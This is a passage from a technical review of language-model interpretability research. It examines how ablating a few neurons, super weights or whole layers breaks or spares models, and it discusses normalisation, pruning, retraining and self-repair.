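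| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude comes from Gemma-7B, although the abstract attributes it to a 72-billion-parameter model. The largest models were still severely damaged. Llama-3.3-70B answered simple questions with strings of backslashes, and three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks.

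Qwen2.5-32B is an exception. Removing its 45 neurons only just met the criterion, and when Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise instead, the search passed 1,000 neurons without success. The figure of 45 is also only an upper limit, because the search removes neurons from the top of the ranking down, so the total includes any harmless neuron that ranks above a fatal one.

For passages of at least ten tokens, the search returned the same neurons whatever the subject or language of the text. Removing the neurons found in one version of a model also broke related versions. For instance, removing the seven found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct raised the perplexity of the original Llama-3-70B from 4.35 to 33 million.

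### The sudden threshold

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has three critical neurons. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with the first neuron removed and 0.46 with the first two removed. With all three removed, the probability was 0.000005, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher.

Qin and colleagues examined this threshold by removing every possible combination of the four critical neurons in two smaller models.

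| Neurons removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

In the table, the model keeps working as long as any one of the four neurons remains, which makes the set an OR gate with four inputs. Qin and colleagues (2026), in conference slides about the work, describe critical neurons as a "highly interdependent computational unit", but this result suggests they are closer to independent. If each neuron depended on the others, removing one would disable them all.

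The test shows that removing only part of this set doesn't break the model. It doesn't rule out a smaller set elsewhere in the model whose removal would break it, because Qin and colleagues tried only combinations of the four neurons they had ranked highest.

### Keystone neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are highly active whatever the task. They gave each model four prompts: a general knowledge question, a maths problem, a programming exercise and a maths problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they averaged the size of every neuron's activation over the tokens of the model's response, then selected the most active neurons in each type of weight matrix in each layer. They kept only the neurons selected for all four prompts and zeroed a growing share of them until the model failed.

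The resulting set, called keystone neurons, has 30 members in Llama-3.1-8B, 90 in its instruction-tuned version, and 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which is divided into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token. Repeating the selection with five separate groups of prompts gave similar sets, with an average Jaccard similarity between 74% and 97%, depending on the model.

Zeroing the keystone neurons reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks in every model, although in Qwen3-8B perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Ji and colleagues compared this with several controls in which they removed the same number of neurons.

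| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU | Qwen, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Random, all from one type of matrix | 70.2–71.8% | 45.0–49.8% | 74.0–79.5% | 62.8–76.4% |
| Neurons with large weights | 67.6% | 29.5% | 45.2% | 10.8% |

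Removing neurons at random from the Llama model brought all four scores to zero only after about 144,000 were gone, 1,600 times as many as in the keystone set. The number of neurons and the type of matrix therefore can't explain why the model collapses when the keystone set is removed.

The last control is less decisive because it selects neurons by the size of their weights, whereas Ji and colleagues selected keystone neurons by the size of their activations. A neuron with modest weights can have a very large output if its input matches them closely. None of the controls removed other neurons with equally large outputs, so the model may fail because it has lost its strongest signals, regardless of what they represent.

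Ji and colleagues also multiplied the keystone neurons' outputs by various factors in two Qwen2.5 models. Performance fell steeply when they made the outputs larger or smaller, while they could rescale random neurons over a much wider range without such a drop. They conclude that training calibrates the outputs of keystone neurons precisely. But a signal much larger than the others would also be sensitive to rescaling, so this result doesn't show what the neurons do.

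### Collapse in models that see

Models that take images as well as text usually combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors, with an ordinary language model. A connecting module converts the vectors into input the language model can use. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, asked which of these parts contains the neurons whose removal breaks the model.

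They asked two models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, to describe pictures of objects such as dogs and sofas. Besides perplexity, they measured the CLIP score, which uses a separate model to estimate how well a description matches its image. They treated scores below 22 as no better than a random match.

In LLaVA, zeroing four outputs of the language model's MLP blocks was enough to break the model for all ten kinds of object. Breaking it by zeroing units inside the blocks took five. With these five units, the collapse had two stages. As Lu and colleagues removed the first four, the CLIP score for pictures of cars fell from 31 to 21 while perplexity hardly changed, and the descriptions began to include meaningless fragments. Removing the fifth multiplied perplexity by more than a thousand and left no usable text. Lu and colleagues liken the first stage to expressive aphasia, in which a person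 understands language but has trouble producing it. This comparison goes further than the evidence, because stable perplexity doesn't show that the model still understood the pictures.

Damage to the visual parts had a different effect. In LLaVA, Lu and colleagues had to zero 17–30% of the vision encoder or 61–97% of the connecting module to bring the CLIP score below 22. Perplexity then rose at most about fivefold. The model still wrote fluently but no longer described what was in the picture.

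Lu and colleagues removed between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons from InstructBLIP's language model before it collapsed, far more than for LLaVA, but this may be because they ranked the two models' neurons differently. They ranked LLaVA's by activation alone, and InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change would affect the loss. The second method may have ranked the neurons that matter most too low. InstructBLIP's language model is Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of the original Llama-7B, and removing a single weight from Llama-7B is enough to stop it producing meaningful text. Lu and colleagues say their method finds sets that are sufficient to cause collapse but may not be the smallest.

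### Why the percentages can't be compared

These papers describe their sets as tiny fractions of the model, but they count different things. The table shows four totals for a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

| What counts as a neuron | Total |
|---|---|
| A hidden unit in an MLP block | 458,752 |
| Ji and colleagues: a row or column of an attention or MLP matrix | 1,245,184 |
| Eswar and colleagues: a row that produces one output of any matrix | 1,376,256 |
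| Qin and colleagues: total implied by their percentage | about 226 million |

Qin and colleagues report that five neurons are 2.21 × 10⁻⁸ of the total in Llama-3-8B, which implies a total of about 226 million. For the Llama models they tested, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the implied total is always about 160 to 165 times the number of matrix outputs. They may therefore have counted each output many times, perhaps once for every token position.

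The difference makes the percentages misleading. The keystone set in Llama-3.1-8B has six times as many neurons as the critical set in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but as a share of all neurons it appears about 1,000 times as large. Neuron counts are a better guide, although removing a "neuron" is not the same intervention in every case. In LLaVA, for example, a "neuron" at the output of an MLP block is one of 4,096 coordinates, each of which combines contributions from 11,008 hidden units.

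### The path from one weight to the whole model

A single weight can be as important as any of these neurons. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing one parameter, which they call a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude. Other researchers have studied the neuron and the residual-stream coordinate that the super weight in Llama-2-7B connects, so we can follow its effect step by step.

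Apple's summary of its research, *the super weight*, places the weight in the MLP output matrix of layer 1, where it carries the output of neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533 of the residual stream (all counted from zero). *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the first token of the text activates this neuron very strongly, while later tokens barely activate it.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that coordinate 2533, at the other end of the connection, takes a value of about 2,600 at the first token, compared with a typical value in the model of about 0.2. One other coordinate, 1415, also takes extreme values, and both can do so again at the first full stop or line break. These massive activations appear abruptly in the second layer and stay nearly constant until the 30th.

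Massive activations also affect how later layers use attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to copy has to attend to something. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In Llama-2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations as soon as those activations appear.

Zeroing neuron 7890, the super weight or the massive activation therefore interrupts the same process, but at different points. Searches over neurons, weights and activations may all be finding the same weakness.

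This may also explain the four fatal outputs in LLaVA, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30, again counting from zero. LLaVA-1.5 uses a language model derived from Llama-2-7B, where two massive activations appear in layer 1 and begin to shrink in about layer 30. The layer 1 outputs probably create these activations and the layer 30 outputs probably cancel them. Comparing the coordinate numbers would confirm this. Qin and colleagues found that critical neurons cluster near the beginning and end of most models. They attribute this to early layers extracting basic features and late ones producing the output, but creating and cancelling a few enormous values would give the same pattern.

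Sun, Chen and colleagues then compared two replacement values for the massive activations in Llama-2-7B, changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting them to their average left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

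Both replacements remove the same information about the text, so the model must break because later layers depend on a constant value. Practically all of the damage from setting the neurons to zero is what Li and Janson call spoofing.

### What normalisation does when a large value disappears

Removing any entry makes normalisation rescale the others, and the change is greatest when the missing entry was very large. Take a token whose vector is (30, 3, 4). Its root mean square is

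$\sqrt{\frac{900 + 9 + 16}{3}} \approx 17.6$

so the next block receives about (1.71, 0.17, 0.23). If we zero the 30, the root mean square falls to about 2.89, and the block receives (0, 1.04, 1.39). The other two entries reach the block about six times as large.

The effect could be much stronger in a real model. If the massive activations at Llama-2-7B's first token are about 2,557 and −1,507, and the other 4,094 entries are typically about 1 in size, zeroing those two would enlarge the rest about 46 times.

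Normalisation can also produce a sudden threshold without any cooperation between neurons. Suppose the vector has four entries of 30 along with the 3 and the 4. The table shows how much larger the two small entries become as we zero the large ones.

| Large entries zeroed | Increase in the small entries |
|---|---|
| One | 1.15 times |
| Two | 1.41 times |
| Three | 1.98 times |
| Four | 12.0 times |

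A single remaining 30 is enough to keep the small entries small, just as any one of the four critical neurons was enough to keep perplexity low in the Llama models.

Qin and colleagues' own data support an explanation based on size. They multiplied the outputs of the critical neurons in two models by different factors.

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
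|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the sign of every output did far less damage than zeroing it. Normalisation uses the squares of the entries, so (−30, 3, 4) has the same root mean square as (30, 3, 4), and the next block receives the same values for the two smaller entries. If the neurons mainly carried a message for later layers, reversing it should have been at least as harmful as removing it. The sign still matters somewhat, since reversing it raised perplexity from 5.5 to 26 in one model and from 8 to 126 in the other.

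Qin and colleagues reject the idea that the neurons they identified are merely outliers in scale. They repeated the ablations with 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers and got almost identical perplexities. That rules out rounding errors and overflow, but a value of 2,600 is an outlier at any precision. They also found that masking up to 1,000 of the neurons with the largest activations didn't reproduce the collapse in three large models. This is better evidence against a simple explanation based on size, though an average over many tokens could hide a value that is enormous only at the first token. In LLaVA, however, Lu and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, and masking the top four made the model collapse.

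They also tested removing the normalisation from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at a time. With the critical neurons masked, perplexity remained between about 67,000 and 3.8 million. However, every other normalisation was still working, and removing even one may damage an intact model. A more direct test would zero the neurons but make each normalisation divide by the same number as in the intact run. If the model recovered, the change of scale would be the main cause of the collapse.

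### Recent tests of the explanation

Normalisation at the first token can't fully explain the damage, because the model also fails to predict the words after that token. Damage at one token can reach the others only through attention.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in LLaMA3-8B, zeroing the first MLP block's contribution to only the first token prevented attention sinks from forming at any depth. Some models, such as Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, build up massive activations in several stages, and removing one stage had only part of the effect on the model's internal states. This is another possible reason why breaking a model may require removing several neurons. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that sinks appear in the layers after the first token's vector suddenly grows.

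However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations and attention sinks separate when the usual arrangement of normalising the input to each block is changed. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* explains how other changes, such as gates or extra biases in attention, can remove massive activations while largely preserving the sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found that models they trained with explicit biases in attention did not develop massive activations. The weakness therefore depends at least partly on a design choice.

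Size is also a poor guide to which activations and weights are essential. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that suppressing some massive activations neither raises perplexity sharply nor severely harms performance on other tasks. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed between one and six published super weights in each of five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In Mistral-7B, zeroing a single weight made perplexity infinite. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices, with no measurable effect.

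Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing super weights is not universal. Their results for the second group of models can't establish this, because they selected the weights to remove from those models by a different method. That method probably missed the weak point in one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, since Qin and colleagues broke its instruction-tuned version by removing four neurons.

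### Backbone or weak point?

Ji and colleagues describe keystone neurons as a backbone that supports the model's abilities. They may instead be a numerical weak point. Later layers may work properly only when certain large values stay in their normal range, even though those values encode little of the model's knowledge or behaviour.

The main evidence for a backbone is that the model still fails when the keystone activations are replaced with constants other than zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues replaced them with each neuron's average over a response or with its value at the first generated token. Accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark, as it did with zeroing. They conclude that the model needs the precise activation at each token. If so, keystone neurons differ from the massive activations in Llama-2-7B, which Sun, Chen and colleagues could replace with their averages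 without hurting performance.

But the two experiments used different constants. Sun, Chen and colleagues restored large values at the tokens where those values normally occur. Ji and colleagues took their constants from the model's response, which begins after the prompt, so an average over the response excludes any extreme value at the first token of the text. If Ji and colleagues also applied the replacement while the model processed the prompt, it would have erased that value almost as effectively as zeroing.

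Ji and colleagues found that keystone neurons are unusual in having large activations that vary little from token to token. Replacing a nearly constant value with its average should change it only slightly, yet the model collapsed. Small errors in 90 neurons may add up, or the values may vary much more on the prompt than in the response. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average for each position, including the first, would help distinguish these explanations.

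In another control, Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron with a random one from the same matrix and layer. The model collapsed again, which they take as evidence that the failure isn't specific to setting neurons to zero. But a random neuron's output is usually of ordinary size, so this replacement also removes the large signal.

Ji and colleagues also cite the benefits of training only the weights of keystone neurons. Training these weights on maths problems raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 51.2%, while the same training on all its weights lowered it to 31.4%. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gained more, from 23.6% to 29.8%. These results show that small adjustments to the selected weights are useful, but they didn't compare training keystone neurons with training an equal number of random ones.

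Subramanian and colleagues compared training super weights with training random weights. When they trained only the 4,096 weights they had selected as super weights, OLMo-1B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell to chance. Training 4,096 random weights from the same matrices raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they tried only one random set. This is the opposite of what we would expect if super weights were a backbone, and it suggests that a model can depend on a parameter that is a bad place to store anything new.

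The sets of three to ten neurons seem better described as a "numerical weak point". The constants that rescue Llama-2 and the mild effect of reversing signs are both hard to explain if these neurons contain the model's abilities. The larger keystone sets may include a few such neurons alongside many that do carry information, and removing the whole set at once can't distinguish the two kinds.

### How a fatal neuron creates a false location

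Suppose a researcher zeroes 1,000 MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B that were selected for their link to arithmetic, and the set includes neuron 7890 in layer 1. This would remove the super weight's contribution and probably break the model, so arithmetic would fail along with any other behaviour the researcher tested. A second researcher studying French could include the same neuron and appear to have found the neurons responsible for French.

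Random controls are unlikely to reveal the mistake. Layer 1 has 11,008 MLP neurons. If 100 of the targeted neurons are in that layer, a layer-matched random set has a 0.9% chance of including neuron 7890, and the chance that 19 such sets all miss it is about 84%. If the model fails only when four particular neurons are removed together, the chance that a random set breaks it is far smaller.

Selection methods that favour highly active neurons are the most likely to pick fatal ones, because a neuron with very large outputs will rank highly for almost any task. Testing other behaviours would reveal the wider damage. The researcher could then restore the known fatal neurons and repeat the ablation. If arithmetic recovers, the original result depended on those neurons. If arithmetic still fails but the model can handle French and general text, the remaining neurons are much better candidates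 for where arithmetic is located.

Restricting an ablation to particular tokens also helps prevent this kind of collapse. Shilov and colleagues removed the "an" neurons only at the last token of each prompt, which left the massive activations at the first token intact. This method can cause such a collapse only if the last token is one that the rest of the model relies on.

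## Experiments that remove whole layers

Zeroing four neurons is enough to break Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, yet many models can lose an entire layer, with all its attention heads and thousands of MLP neurons, and still predict text well. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) removed 31 layers of LLaMA-2-7B one at a time and found that 21 of the removals raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Engineers remove such layers to make models smaller and faster, a technique called depth pruning. Removing a layer can also help locate a behaviour, because a model that can still do a task without the layer doesn't need it for that task.

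### Why a model can run without a layer

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so removing one deletes a single term from a long sum. The later terms also change, because each layer's output depends on the stream it receives. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) reason in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that these changes will be small if the removed layer would have altered the stream only slightly.

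Deep layers often do alter it only slightly, and Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, explain why. Each block normalises its input, which keeps its output about the same size at any depth, while the stream grows as the outputs accumulate. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. A stream of length 1 turns by 45 degrees, but one that has grown to length 5 turns by only 11. The derivation covers untrained models, though Men and colleagues observed the same pattern in trained ones. They use it to score each layer's "Block Influence" from the stream entering the layer, $x_l$, and the stream leaving it, $x_{l+1}$:

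$BI_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(x_l, x_{l+1})\right]$

The two layers in the example score 0.29 and 0.02, and the method removes the lowest-scoring layers first. But the score measures only how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream. A layer that makes a small adjustment will look dispensable even if later layers depend on that adjustment.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) suggests that residual connections also let training build an ensemble of fairly short computations, few of which depend on any one layer. This has some support from image networks, which tolerated the loss of a layer only if they had residual connections, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in language models, computations in the second half of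 the layers depend little on each other, although nearly all layers matter for the current prediction.

### The first and last layers

Removing the first layer usually ruins a model's predictions. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models that Lad and colleagues tested, it left the predictions spread across many tokens. They describe this layer as an extension of the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, because every later layer learned to work with its output. Replacing its weights with another layer's doesn't help either. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports that, in GPT-2 Medium, copying weights in the more harmful direction produced a KL divergence of 2.60 for the first two layers and 0.036 for the fifth and sixth.

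Other early layers can be just as important. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed layers in adjacent pairs. For 3 of the 16 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, removing that pair alone more than doubled perplexity. Across their four models, such pairs were usually the first ones. Massive activations may be part of the reason, since they first appear in the second layer of Llama-2-7B and later layers rely on them.

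The last layer matters for a different reason. In Men and colleagues' test, removing it raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its attention block gave 7.65, and removing only its MLP block gave 12.35. Men and colleagues therefore suggest that this MLP is effectively part of the classifier that turns the final vector into token probabilities. The last layer is less consistently important than the first. Swapping the last two layers broke the Pythia models but largely preserved GPT-2's predictions, and the tuned-lens paper found that only the first layer was crucial.

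### How surviving scores suggested redundancy

In 2024 several papers reported that models could lose many layers with little effect on their scores in standard tests. Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B, and its MMLU score fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%. They concluded that large language models have many redundant layers. Gromov and colleagues removed a continuous block of layers and then briefly retrained the models. MMLU scores stayed almost flat until they had removed about half the layers in the Llama-2 models, or a fifth in the Qwen models, and then dropped to the level of guessing. Lad and colleagues removed a single layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy.

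The same papers also show serious damage. Pruning cut Llama-2-7B's score for summarising news articles from 19.4 to 0.67. When Men and colleagues pruned a compressed version of the model, perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8 while MMLU stayed at about 43%. A multiple-choice score falls only when a wrong option overtakes the right one, so it can stay steady despite a large loss of quality.

Multiple choice is only part of the explanation. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B began to lose accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as soon as they removed any layers. Its accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly flat, even when it had to write out its reasoning first. The researchers suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge. However, the intact model scored only about 43% on the written version of MMLU, compared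 with 69% on the usual one, so its score on the written version had less room to fall.

A layer that is redundant by one measure can be essential by another. Su and colleagues removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B and reduced the damage with a simple mathematical repair. Removing the layers that mattered least for predicting Wikipedia text gave a perplexity of 22.6, but the MMLU score fell to about the level of guessing. Removing layers with low Block Influence gave a worse perplexity, 39.4, but left the MMLU score at 67.1%. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict between perplexity and common-sense questions. They conclude that redundancy depends on the data and objective used to measure it, and is not a fixed property of the model.

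The effect of removing a layer also depends on which other layers are still there. Su and colleagues found that, outside the critical layers, removing two nearby pairs of layers together did more damage than the sum of removing each pair alone. As with the inputs to an OR gate, each layer can look unnecessary when removed alone. The extra damage remained when they replaced a missing layer with its average contribution, so they attribute it to lost computation rather than the loss of a constant that later layers depend on.

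### Removing one layer at a time

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, looked more closely at what goes wrong when layers are removed. They removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, generally keeping the first layer because removing it gave such poor results. They tested the models on GSM8K, HumanEval+'s programming exercises and XSum's news summarisation task.

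Removing some early layers in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama made little difference. Removing other layers sharply reduced performance in maths or programming, and the depth of these layers varied between models and tasks. Performance in summarising was mostly stable, except where the model's writing broke down generally.

Earlier researchers had mostly blamed such failures on models getting stuck in loops. Shrestha and colleagues checked this with two measures of repetition. In Qwen, removing layer 2 increased repetition and lowered task scores. But near the layers whose removal sharply lowered maths and programming scores in Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely intact, so loops can't explain those failures. In Mistral, removing layer 24 steeply increased repetition without a corresponding fall in task scores, because the model gave a valid answer and then kept rambling. A researcher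 who judged Mistral by its repetition would wrongly conclude that it had lost those abilities.

Summarisation isn't always the more robust ability either. In a later experiment, Shrestha and colleagues removed two layers from the end of Llama and retrained it. The model kept 87% of its original GSM8K score but only 4% of its XSum score. It may have lost the ability to summarise, or it may have kept writing after finishing the summary, which would sharply lower a score based on overlap with a short reference summary.

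### Testing arithmetic on a single token

One mistake by a pruned model shows how a fluent answer can fail. The model was asked how many eggs Gary collects each week if he started with four chickens, now has eight times as many, and each lays six eggs a day. It correctly worked out that he has 32 chickens, but gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It also set out the remaining step correctly but got that multiplication wrong.

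A slight loss of reliability could look like the loss of a whole ability, such as arithmetic, because a long answer gives a damaged model many chances to go wrong. If each token had a 1% chance of containing a fatal error, a 100-token answer would avoid one only 37% of the time.

Shrestha and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only the first token of the answer. They gave the models 200 prompts such as "Question: What is (7 + 5) - 6? Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the ten digits. They counted an answer as right if the correct digit had the highest probability. The model wrote nothing before answering, so it couldn't get stuck in a loop or build on an earlier mistake. Because they compared only digits, a model that would have begun with a word could still get the answer right.

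Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially reduced both its accuracy and the probability of the correct digit. Removing roughly the same layers had also lowered GSM8K scores. Trouble generating long answers therefore can't fully explain those lower scores, and Shrestha and colleagues conclude that removing the layers damages arithmetic itself.

The test still doesn't show that the damage is specific to arithmetic, because the model also has to read the prompt, keep track of the brackets and bring the numbers to the final position. If accuracy stayed high on a matching set of questions with one-token answers about capital cities or word meanings, general damage would be a much less likely explanation. Replacing the layer's output with its average would also show whether arithmetic failed because of a missing constant.

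The programming errors call for similar caution. In Qwen, removing layer 23 sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced parentheses. One pruned model wrote a sensible program for turning a list into a palindrome but closed a square bracket with a round one, which is enough to stop a program from running. Shrestha and colleagues describe this as a loss of the ability to track parentheses, but they did not run a first-token test for brackets, so the evidence is weaker than it is for arithmetic. Such a test could give the model a correct program up to the point where a bracket must close, then compare the probabilities of the possible brackets.

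### Was the ability deleted or disrupted?

Retraining can help show whether removing layers deletes an ability or only prevents the model from using it. Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen and eight each from Llama and Mistral, so their results don't apply directly to the single layers discussed above. They had each intact model generate eight answers to every GSM8K training problem, then retrained all the weights of its pruned version on about 54,000 of those answers.

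In other experiments, the researchers retrained pruned models on the intact models' answers to broader sets of instructions, updating only a small number of added weights. The last column of the table gives the best GSM8K result from those experiments. The layers removed were not always the same as in the GSM8K retraining.

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Retrained on GSM8K | Retrained on broader instructions |
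|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% | 19.4% |

Llama recovered from 0.9% to 51.5% after retraining, so 24 layers can support much of this ability. Retraining on tens of thousands of worked answers could have taught the model a new way to solve the problems, so the recovery doesn't show that the damaged model still had the ability.

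Llama's results with Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 general instructions, are better evidence that the ability had survived. Retraining on the intact model's answers to these instructions brought GSM8K accuracy to 57.4%, which seems too high for a model learning school maths from scratch on such general material. Retraining on Alpaca's original answers gave only 25.2%, so part of the benefit may come from restoring the model's usual way of answering.

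Other experiments also point to disruption. Gromov and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which layers to remove from Llama-2-70B. One did much more damage at first, but after brief retraining on ordinary web text the results were similar. They infer that retraining repairs the mismatch where the remaining layers meet rather than adding new knowledge. Su and colleagues reduced the damage without training the model, by fitting a matrix that estimates the stream after the gap from the last MLP output before it. For one set of eight layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered perplexity from 33.6 to 26.8, compared with 13.7 in the intact model. The matrix may correct a mismatch, but it may also approximate a simple part of what the missing layers computed.

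Some of the loss persisted after retraining. Shrestha and colleagues' best broadly retrained Llama model averaged about 90% of its original performance on classification tests, but only 63% on tests of maths, programming and summarisation. On the first-token arithmetic test, retrained Llama scored about 50%, down from 60% before pruning. These questions were difficult even for the intact model, perhaps because it had to do two calculations without writing down the first result.

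Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, which has half of its parent's layers, is a harsher example. Its makers trained it on about 94 billion tokens after pruning. Shrestha and colleagues then retrained it on the broader instructions, but it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K and still had a large deficit on the first-token test. They caution that this model differs from their own in many ways, and that its makers report better results after further training on maths and code.

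A failure to recover doesn't prove that the removed layers contained the ability. The training may have been unsuitable. Llama and Mistral scored higher than the 51.5% and 11.3% in the table when trained on broader instructions, and Mistral reached 28.5% in another experiment that added reinforcement learning on maths problems. A pruned model also has fewer steps in which to process each token, so it may do worse on calculations that need many steps, whichever layers are missing. Removing different sets of eight layers and retraining each model in the same way could help separate these explanations. If every set left the same deficit, the loss of depth would be a more likely cause than the loss of particular layers.

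### What a sharp drop at one layer supports

If removing one layer sharply reduces a model's accuracy at arithmetic, the model needs that layer for arithmetic when the other layers are left unchanged. This doesn't show that arithmetic is stored there. The layer might do the calculation, move the numbers to the position where a later layer adds them, or keep the residual stream in a form that later layers can use.

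Retraining a model with only that layer missing would narrow the possibilities, especially if the training text contained no arithmetic. If accuracy recovered, the rest of the model probably still had most of what it needed, and the original drop came largely from disruption. If it didn't recover, the layer would be more likely to do part of the calculation. A researcher could then take the layer's output from a run on one sum and patch it into a run on another, at the token where the answer is due. If the answer changed to match the first sum, the layer's output would carry information that determines the answer, but an earlier layer might still have done the calculation.

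## Experiments that watch how the rest of the network responds

Retraining lets a damaged model recover by changing its weights, but a model can also partly recover without training. Ablating a component changes the input to later components in the same run, so their outputs change too. If those changes favour the original answer, they offset some of the damage and can make an important component look useless. Researchers call this self-repair, although nothing in the network detects a fault.

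To measure self-repair, researchers run the model intact and then with a component ablated, and record what each component adds to the raw score, or logit, of the correct word. The final residual stream is a sum, so if they hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed, each component adds a definite amount to the score, called its direct effect. A component's total effect is the change in the score when they ablate it and let later components respond.

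In the example below, a researcher removes component A, and two later components respond.

| Component | Intact model | After removing A |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | 0 |
| B, which supports the answer | +1 | +2.5 |
| C, which opposes the answer | −2 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | +3 | +3 |
| Score | 6 | 5 |

A contributes 4 units, but removing it costs only 1. The repair is the change in the score minus the change in A's own contribution:

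$\text{repair} = (-1) - (-4) = 3$

Half of the repair comes from B contributing more, and half from C opposing less. A researcher who looked only at the final score would see a loss of 1 and couldn't tell A from a component that contributed 1 unit and had no effect on the others.

The direct effect can also mislead by understating a component's importance. A component may add nothing directly to the score, yet the model may fail without it because later layers use the information it supplies.

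### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP block with the same block's output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and tracked the score of the word the intact model ranked highest.

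The researchers expected that ablating a block would lower the score by at least the block's direct effect, because it might also disrupt later layers. For most blocks and prompts, the score fell by less. When they ablated the attention block in layer 18 on one prompt, the attention block in layer 20 contributed much more to the score, while the contributions of the other attention blocks hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

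The late MLP blocks responded too. In the intact model, they often lowered the score of the top word, but less so after researchers ablated an attention block that had supported that word. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The response was also fairly regular in places. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the block's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response across prompts.

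Earlier researchers had seen backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that training with dropout caused them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour robust networks.

### Single heads, normalisation and anti-erasure

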